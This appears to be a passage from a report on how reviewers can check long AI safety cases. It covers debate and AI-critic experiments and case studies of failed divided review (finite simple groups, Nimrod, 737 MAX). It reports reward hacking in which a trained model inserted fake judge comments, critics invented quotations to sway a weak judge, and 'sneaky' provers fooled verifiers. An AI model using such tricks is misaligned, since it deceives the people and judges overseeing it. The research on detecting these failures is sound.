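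Judges who saw a claim with no argument could only guess. With two-level arguments, which had about four steps on average, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and this result depended on a harsh rule. In effect, an argument failed if one judge's estimate for one step was below about 23%. Under a milder rule, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, and were right less than 60% of the time.

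For eight of those nine false claims, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims were that he discussed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and that he was excited the film was spreading. The judges accepted the step from these subclaims to the claim. But Ebert was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected his excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations.

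This resembles the mistake in line 6 of the case for the model M, which generalized from well-defended networks to all networks. Dividing the argument did not hide that mistake, because whoever judged the step saw the claim and all four subclaims together. Assigning someone to check line 6 is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough.

In Ought's experiments with arguments of one to five steps about a single page of text, judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought could not show that two levels worked better than one. It had hoped to move on to arguments five levels deep about whole collections of books.

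### Debates about a hidden text

In a debate, one judge can see the whole argument and hear from an opponent. The first results with real judges were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers to hard questions about long texts. Neither one nor two rounds of argument made the judges significantly more accurate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with questions from the same collection. The judges could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement called consultancy. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that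 many of the errors in consultancy happened because the adviser withheld the important evidence.

A year later, AI debaters had improved enough to help human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected 953 judgments about texts hidden from the judges. People chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Judges who chose wrongly after a debate usually did so because the debater defending the right answer had picked poor quotations.

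Consultancy is easy to beat, which explains part of the change since 2022. A judge who always trusts the adviser is wrong half the time, whereas in a debate one debater always argues for the right answer. The hidden text also matters, because a debater who has read the story can find the sentence that settles the question, and the judge then only has to read that sentence.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated these two effects. It used weaker language models in place of human judges and added questions about mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. Judges did clearly better with debate than with no help only when the text was hidden from them, and the results on the other questions were mixed.

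Debate may therefore be most useful to a reviewer who lacks access to the records. A debater who had searched Anthropic's logs could have told a reader of the February risk report, in one sentence, that the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations. The same debater would help much less with an argument that is hard to follow even when the reader has all the evidence.

The hidden-text experiments so far are evidence against an important worry about debate, that more persuasive systems will fool more judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win debates against itself and found that judges became more accurate as it improved (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that debate was the only arrangement they tried that gave a significant result of this kind.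 When judges had a single adviser instead, Khan and colleagues had found that stronger advisers led to worse judgments.

### Human judges who can see the question

A reviewer usually knows what the developer concluded, and expects a capable developer or model to be right more often than not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with 192 people and older OpenAI models. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After a first guess, they questioned a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. It had answered three of the four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

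People were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% if they had just copied its answers. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. Those questions matter most in a review, because a reviewer is useful only if they catch the developer's mistakes.

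In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's answers by searching online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who searches online to check a bad safety case could likewise become more confident in it.

Reviewers may also have strong views before they start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, using sources the researchers supplied. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single copy made little difference.

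Much of debate's advantage came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. When a single adviser argued against a correct answer, only about half of all judges kept it.

The most recent of these experiments had much stronger debaters. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). They arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a wrong general belief about their topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

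Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when they read a debate about the question they had to answer. The table compares this result with the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Debaters | Right before and after debate | Right before and after a single adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden text | language models | 88% after | 78% after |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
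| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The gain in the last row is the largest, but the judges started at 41%, and tossing a coin would have brought them to about 50%. Even after reading arguments from a very capable model, more than four in ten chose the wrong one of two answers. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts in each field verify them, so the answer key may contain some errors.

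Confident judges were more often right. In a pool that included people from the group sessions, 61% of judges were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the judges. A decision-maker could reasonably ask reviewers how sure they are, but should still expect about one in four of the confident ones to be wrong.

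Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's answers. When each person read the debate and the group then voted, with more weight for confident votes, groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Talking the case over did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% of people right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This favours having several people each read the whole argument and record their verdicts before they meet, which is different from giving each of them a chapter.

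### One good critique

Companies would like to use AI judges because models are cheaper and faster than people. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some of these judges more accurate and others less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. They also required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict. When two of the three copies started from the right general belief, the panels' accuracy fell from 93% to 82% during the discussion.

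Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates the successes from the failures. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model could agree or object. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with hearing only the defence. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The table also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

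| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4, not significant | 82%, 31% |
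| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2, not significant | 67%, 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the disagreement without looking into it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a reviewer gains nothing from an objection by only noting that "concerns were raised".

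Where the critic helped, nearly all the benefit came from its first statement, and further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts. A company could therefore get much of the value of a debate by asking an independent critic to write one page against its safety case, as in the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, and giving that page to the reviewer. This may not hold for problems that are harder to check than a program or a puzzle.

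### Critics under pressure

Companies may also use a judge's verdicts as rewards, so that a model learns to produce answers that the judge accepts. The model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated this kind of training in 2026 by sampling many answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selecting those that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, this raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct answers. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference, although the main tests covered only 28 questions.

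Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon began inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its answers. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were right.

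With a critic, the model did not develop these tricks, and its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with the actual answers gave 77.3%. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic, while without a critic it later fell. A developer with no answer key could not tell when to stop training to avoid that fall.

But the critic learned tricks too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time because length impressed the judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question and put its accusations in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the opponent reply improved the judge's decisions, although the reply also used a lot of capital letters.

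A limit of 150 words leaves enough room to say that line 2 of M's case covers only well-defended networks, but perhaps not to explain a subtler mistake, such as a statistical test in chapter six that depends on an assumption chapter two rules out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that a critic learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth, even when they rewarded it using the correct answers, so finding a flaw and getting someone to see it seem to be separate skills.

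### Training arguments to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school-level mathematics problems. They call an argument legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions less legible, so they trained it in repeated rounds, together with a small model called the verifier:

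1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. The verifier trains again, now with the new solutions, and the next round begins.

Suppose the problem is how long four boxes of 12 eggs will last a cook who uses three a day. The helpful prover earns a reward for writing that 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 ÷ 3 = 16 days, in a form the verifier can follow. The sneaky prover earns one if it gets the verifier to accept 12 days, perhaps by giving a plausible reason to ignore one box. Once the verifier learns to notice that trick, the sneaky prover needs another, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a stricter verifier will still accept.

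The verifier became harder to fool over the course of training. Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the provers on human judgments, and it suggests that solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easier for a person to check.

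But people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same process that produced clearer correct arguments also produced more convincing wrong ones. The researchers knew which prover had written each solution, but someone reviewing a well-written safety case can't tell from the clarity of the writing alone whether its author resembles the helpful prover or the sneaky one.

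A model that must find the right answer and make it easy to check is also less accurate than one that only has to find the answer. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and training another to translate the finished solution into a form that is easier to check. In the experiments, this improved legibility without making the system less accurate, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers. They suspect that part of the original tax arose because the model had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

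Splitting the job of checking a safety case means that the reviewer must also trust the translation. If it is unfaithful, the reviewer will check an argument that the developer never relied on. The same problem arose with mathematics papers whose Lean code proved something other than the theorem in the text.

### AI critics as assistants

AI can help a reviewer without a formal debate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared models that OpenAI had trained to criticise code with contractors whom the company paid to review it. A language model had written the code, and the errors in it had arisen naturally. People preferred the trained models' critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases, and the trained models caught more bugs. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

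The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which takes enough skill to tell a real bug from an imaginary one.

False alarms also make a critic less credible. Arcadia Alignment did not give its critics time to reason before responding, and they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then the judge was suspicious. A human reviewer who had spent a morning on three false alarms might also give the fourth less attention.

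More recent critics can do better. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairs of models that benefited, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved a wrong answer and seldom invented a flaw.

That kind of mistake is harder for a reviewer to notice, because a missed flaw leaves nothing to investigate. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three AI judges for it by changing a number in one intermediate step of each of 720 mathematics solutions, so that the step no longer fitted those around it. The judges had accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and they accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones.

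The judges did react when only the final answer was wrong. But when the researchers changed the whole solution to match the wrong answer, two of the judges accepted it more often, one of them 54% of the time. They seemed to be checking mainly that the reasoning matched the conclusion. In M's case, such a judge might object if the company reported 200 failed attempts in one place and 180 in another, but accept an argument that gave the same false figure throughout.

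Human reasoning can also be difficult for AI judges to assess. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested them on grading real students' mathematics, and every model made severe errors in at least 26% of cases. When a second person graded the same work, their marks never differed severely from the first grader's. The models included GPT-5.2, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the rate may now be lower. Anyone planning to use an AI reviewer could measure its error rate in a day by running the same kind of test with planted errors.

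*FindTheFlaws* (2025) found the opposite in medicine. It asked AI models and people with medical expertise to find errors in answers to clinical questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both now old, beat the human baseline on nearly every measure. But the experts agreed with one another only about 54% of the time on the main comparison. When experts disagree that much, a critic's score depends heavily on which expert supplied the answer key.

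### Questions with no answer key

All of these experiments needed an answer key to count the judges' mistakes. A key can record whether a story supports an answer or whether a program passes its tests, but nobody has a key for whether M is safe enough to release. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect AI judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions like that. Human judges who weighed COVID-19 claims were wrong 30% of the time, even though every claim had an answer in the key and published evidence behind it.

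The arguments were also short. The two debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues wrote at most 600 words between them. Anthropic's June system card is about 160 times as long, and its claims depend on one another across chapters. Judges' ability to choose between two 300-word arguments does not show that they could find where one chapter undermines another.

None of the experiments tested an author more capable than every available critic. In most of the debates between AI systems, both sides were copies of one model. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only if it was better than the judge. If a company's strongest model writes the case for M, its best critic may be another copy of the same model, with the same blind spots. If the model has hidden aims, the copy may share them. A weaker critic from another company would be more independent but might miss the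 flaw.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how a growing gap in ability affects oversight, using four games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best at a given gap, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the model it oversaw became stronger. The judge in the debates did better when its own general ability was higher, so a better reviewer should help. The games had known outcomes and assumed that both debaters would really compete.

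Researchers could get closer to a real review by planting faults in a full-length safety case, as Baxt and colleagues did in a medical paper. A strong model could try to hide the faults while people and other models spent several weeks looking for them. The researchers could then count how many of the planted faults each reviewer found. They still couldn't score a reviewer's verdict on the top-level claim, or know how many faults the case already had.

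## Cases in which the parts were reviewed and the whole was not

The next three arguments are the proof of a famous theorem, the safety case for a military aircraft, and the set of documents behind the approval of an airliner. Nobody planted their faults, and all three were far longer than anything in the experiments. People relied on them until later work or an official inquiry showed what was wrong.

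These cases are well known because the systems failed, so they can't show how often divided review fails. Suppose teams divide the review of 10,000 large systems and miss a fatal flaw in 1% of them. For another 100 systems, one person reads the whole argument and misses a fatal flaw in 5%. A list of the resulting disasters would contain 100 systems with divided reviews and only five with a single reader, even though the single readers missed fatal flaws five times as often. The cases are more useful for seeing how a fault got past its reviewers and whether one person reviewing the whole would probably have caught it.

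### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification theorem, for which Axiom has announced a formal proof, is the result that the list of finite simple groups is complete. To prove it, mathematicians sorted the simple groups that might exist into types and showed, type by type, that none was missing from the list. Every part of the argument is necessary, because an unknown group could belong to a type that nobody has checked. A safety case that goes through a list of hazards has the same structure.

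According to *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023), more than a hundred mathematicians worked on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, with no central team. Daniel Gorenstein, whose 16-step plan was the closest thing the project had to management, estimated in 1980 that the proof filled 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. A book he later co-wrote gave its length as 10,000 to 15,000 pages.

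Even single papers did not always get a full check. Paul Fong, who reviewed a 260-page paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, admitted that he had not read or followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter. When an interviewer asked about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Group theorists accepted such papers partly because they knew and trusted the authors.

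Gorenstein announced that the proof had been complete since February 1981. One of the last parts dealt with the "quasithin" groups, and for this part everyone relied on a result that Geoff Mason had announced in about 1980 but never published. Mason's manuscript ran to 800 pages, according to Ronan's *The Classification*. Only a few people had copies, and they received it slowly, a section at a time. *Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher 1998) explains that this is why nobody realised until the 1990s that the manuscript was incomplete. Aschbacher himself had read it only superficially.

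Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith took seven years to close the gap, according to Plus Magazine. Their proof, published in 2004, runs to 1,221 pages in two volumes. Aschbacher wrote that it closed the last gap he knew of, "for the moment". By then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for over twenty years. *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Aschbacher, 2004) reports that they had settled nearly all the major problems in finite group theory open before 1980. The gap did no lasting harm because the theorem turned out to be true, and the missing part contained no new group.

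Gorenstein accepted that many of the papers contained "local" errors, which an expert could usually fix on the spot. But he argued that so many people had worked on the subject, from so many directions, that somebody would surely have noticed anything serious. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell test this reasoning against an account by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if somebody reliable is looking, has had enough time and would report a problem, and the report would reach whoever is relying on the silence. Journalists meet these conditions for major news, so people who have heard nothing about their country going to war last week can be confident that it didn't. Hardly anyone had the manuscript on the quasithin groups, so few people could have found and reported an error in it. Likewise, a lack of complaints about chapter six of a safety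 case means little until somebody confirms that a reviewer read it.

Nobody has read the whole proof. At an hour a page, which is very little for such mathematics, it would take six to eight years of full-time work. But finding the quasithin gap did not require reading everything. A list of the parts, recording where each finished proof was and who had read it to the end, would have made the gap easy to see. However, Gorenstein was better placed than anyone to make such a list, and he announced that the proof was complete.

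An expert could not easily have checked the conclusion another way either. A colleague once asked John Thompson, one of the main contributors to the classification, to imagine that he could enter heaven only by finding a group it had missed. Thompson said he would have no chance.

Group theorists have since been writing a second version of the proof, which they expect to fill eleven volumes and 3,000 to 4,000 pages. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the eighth in 2018. The new version is shorter, and readers have to take less on trust because it includes "well-known" results that in some cases nobody had ever published. Time is limited because the people who could repair the original are getting old. Smith said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget."

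### Whether anyone has to survey a proof

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can come to know the conclusion by looking over the whole proof. He was writing about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof used a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Tymoczko accepted that a long proof can be surveyable, and he counted a 255-page proof that forms part of the classification of finite simple groups as surveyable. The classification as a whole fails his test. So either it is not a proof, or mathematicians can know a theorem even though nobody has surveyed its proof.

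Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people are entitled to accept a statement from another person or a computer without first gathering evidence that the source is reliable, unless they have a reason for doubt. On this view, somebody who relies on a computer's proof can have the same kind of mathematical knowledge as somebody who worked through a proof by hand.

Burge's account fits the mathematicians who cited the classification in 1990. They were reasonable to do so, and research would have stopped if they had refused to use any result they had not checked. But Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that group theorists in 1980 could not have known the theorem, however justified they were in believing it, because a large part of the proof did not exist. There was also a good reason for doubt, which only the few people with Mason's manuscript could have discovered. Being entitled to trust others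 doesn't help anyone notice that the work they are relying on is unfinished.

O. Bradley Bassler distinguished local surveyability, which means that a reader can follow each step of a proof in some order, from global surveyability, which means that a reader can see how the whole proof fits together. In the six-line case for the model M, the three specialists had local surveyability but not global. The classification of finite simple groups was nearly the reverse. Gorenstein and perhaps a dozen others had a fairly detailed overview, but one part depended on steps that nobody could follow because nobody had written them down. Somebody who understood only the structure would not have seen this fault, because it was inside a part. The classification therefore gives little support to the view that one reader with a good overview can replace people who check the chapters.

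### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot duct.

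Three design changes, made over twenty years, had created this danger. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected another system to it in about 1979, and made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. An engineer who studied only the duct or only the refuelling equipment could easily have missed what they might do together. The Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, a guide for engineers, warns that a system can be fairly low-risk by itself but dangerous when installed next to another, and gives a fuel tank as an example.

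The safety case was the best opportunity to find the danger. It took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations shared the work:

| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Write the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" |
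| The Ministry of Defence's project team | Manage the work and write the third phase | Did not read the manufacturer's reports carefully, but signed them off |
| QinetiQ, a defence company | Give independent advice | Signed off the work without reading any of the reports |

The fatal hazard was on the list as H73, but BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified, so nobody had properly assessed it. Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004, the company gave the misleading impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That response is about the cause of the fire and does not explain why so many hazards were still open.

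A single careful reader would very probably have noticed that the analysis was unfinished. The reader would only have had to count the hazards that BAE Systems had marked as open, which required no knowledge of fuel systems. Haddon-Cave believed that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident.

One more reader might not have caught the mistake. The project team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". So people looked at the right entry and still misjudged the hazard. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and a new reader might well have assumed the same.

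The documents also lacked information that a reader needed. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call. Very few of the air and ground crews, who knew most about how the aircraft flew and what went wrong with it, had heard of the safety case. Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, lists the "triumph of generalists over specialists" among the themes of the disaster, and a generalist reading the documents alone would not have solved that problem.

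The system was already supposed to include an independent reader, QinetiQ, which broke the regulations by signing without reading. A rule requiring somebody to read the whole case could have produced just one more signature from someone who hadn't read it. Another reader also wouldn't have changed the pressures that chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes, including a target to cut costs by 20% in five years.

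The philosopher John Hardwig wrote about this kind of dependence in 1985. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence alone, and concluded that either people can know things for which only others have the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group. He argued that relying on experts is often more rational than trying to work everything out oneself, but later stressed that this depends on the experts' honesty as well as their competence. The Nimrod case shows why that condition matters. Somebody had done each part of the work for the physics paper, but the people who signed for QinetiQ on the Nimrod had not read the assessment on which they appeared to be giving a second opinion.

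### Haddon-Cave's call for shorter cases

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be easier to read. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he repeated twelve complaints from the Nimrod Review. Safety cases often contained padding to justify invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process and to ignore the substance. He had also seen Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams that were yards long, and he warned that people find false comfort in complexity.

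He recommended that each type of aircraft have a single, concise "risk case", supported by one register of risks. The Ministry of Defence later rejected this idea. The regulator and the armed forces would write the risk case themselves instead of paying a contractor, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. It would be easy to understand and in proportion to the risks. It was meant to give reasonable confirmation that people were managing the risks, without assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe.

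Most of this seems sensible, but a short document would not have been enough. The customer did get a short version of the Nimrod case, as a PowerPoint presentation, and signed it off at that session. Haddon-Cave also quotes a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, about diagrams that claim all hazards have been dealt with but refer the reader to a log that doesn't fully support the claim. A short case has to include the bad news to be useful, and one slide would have been enough to tell the customer that forty per cent of the hazards were still open.

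A short case can also leave more for the reader to take on trust. Haddon-Cave approvingly quotes Lord Cullen, who led inquiries into major British accidents, as saying that a safety case need only point to the methods used and to where the details are. This saves time if someone competent has checked the details, but in the Nimrod case it would have referred the reader to reports that QinetiQ had not opened.

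The Military Aviation Authority, the UK's regulator, wrote its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* partly in response to these criticisms. The manual acknowledges that the problem persisted, and that safety cases had all too often been simply stores of evidence with no coherent thread connecting it to the claim. The manual requires a safety case to be "comprehensible", but Haddon-Cave gives the requirement as "comprehensive" in both of his speeches. The two aims can conflict, because adding hazards and evidence makes a case more complete but harder to follow.

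The manual also describes civil aviation, where an aircraft's manufacturer, the organisation that maintains it and the airline that flies it each argue for the safety of their own part. According to the manual, this works because civil aircraft operate in a stable and well-understood setting. That reasoning is weaker when a manufacturer adds a function that changes how an aircraft behaves.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

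Boeing added such a function to the 737 MAX. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that it is too high and the aircraft may stall. Two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators suspected that in both cases MCAS had acted on false readings from a single faulty sensor, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. The FAA (2021), the American aviation regulator, began the list of safety issues in its own review with MCAS's reliance on one sensor, followed by its ability to reset itself and push the nose down repeatedly.

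The FAA had approved the aircraft and delegated some of the approval work to Boeing's own staff. After the crashes, it asked a panel of officials from ten regulatory bodies to examine how the approval had been done. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, covers the approval of the flight control system and its connections to other systems, as well as flight crew training.

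The panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a "complete and integrated function". There was no unified top-down analysis, and the documents were so long and fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully met the rules, as American Machinist's *FAA Under Fire for 737 MAX Certification Process* reports. The FAA also had too few people overseeing the work. It knew too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's proposals, and Boeing employees doing the delegated work faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

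A simplified example shows how separate reviews can miss a fault like this. One reviewer confirms that the sensor rarely fails. Another confirms that the software responds correctly to whatever the sensor reports. A third confirms that trained pilots can correct an unexpected nose-down movement. All three could be right, but none has checked the combined case, in which the sensor fails, the software keeps commanding the nose down, and the pilots have only seconds to work out the cause.

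This case supports using a single reader more strongly than the other two do, provided that person reads everything about one function rather than the whole aircraft. A competent engineer with all the facts about MCAS in one place would have had a good chance of asking what a single bad sensor reading could do.

But if the submitted documents never described the function as a whole, the reader might not have been able to reconstruct it even after reading every page. A reader inside Boeing might have known more but would have been exposed to the same pressures as the other staff. The task also looks easier now that two crashes have drawn attention to MCAS. Before them, it was one function among many, and the reader would have had to pick it out or give every function the same attention.

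The later correction gives some evidence of what had been missing. Aircraft makers analyse safety from two directions. A top-down analysis starts with something the aircraft might do wrong, such as diving, and works back to possible causes. A bottom-up analysis starts with a failed part, such as a sensor, and traces the effects. In September 2019, Boeing met with a technical advisory board examining the redesign of MCAS. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the meeting led to a document explaining how Boeing's analyses of the aircraft and of its systems fitted together, and how the bottom-up analysis verified them. Boeing also produced an integrated safety assessment, whose final version is dated August 2020. The board accepted both documents. That doesn't prove that they would have prevented the crashes, since by then the people writing and reading them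 knew what to look for.

### Whether a group can know what no member knows

A group may be able to know that an argument is sound even if nobody can read all of it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell defend this view for the classification of finite simple groups. They say that group theorists know the proof in the sense that each part is known to at least one of them and that, between them, they know how the parts fit together. This does not require every member to know the whole proof, or the group to have a mind of its own. In the same way, NASA can know how to build a space shuttle although its programmers cannot make the fuel and its chemists cannot write the software.

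They think this was true of the classification in 2004 if every author still understood their own part, but they admit that some authors had died and that there may have been parts no living person understood. By the same standard, the group did not know the proof in 1981, because knowledge of one part was missing. Tymoczko's requirement can survive in a weaker form if it is enough for a community to be able to survey the proof. Otherwise, philosophers must give up the requirement or deny that anyone has proved the theorem.

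In *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, Habgood-Coote adds a condition that matters more for safety, which is that the whole answer must be available when the group acts. The Nimrod organisations did not meet this condition. Staff at BAE Systems knew that many hazards were still open, and crews knew how the aircraft behaved in service, but that knowledge did not inform the decision to sign, so the group lacked knowledge that its members had. LSE's *Who Knows?* gives a similar example, in which each juror knows that a defendant is guilty but the jury as a body does not, because it lacks the evidence its own standards require.

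This condition is also where a theorem and a safety decision differ most. Mathematicians had no deadline for bringing the parts of the classification together, and they could repair the proof two decades after announcing it. A company that wants to release M next month needs the relevant knowledge in one place by then. Several people could supply it at a meeting, so no one person needs to know all of it. But somebody at that meeting has to know that the testers assumed ten-hour sessions and that the website allows 24-hour ones, or the company will decide without taking the difference into account.

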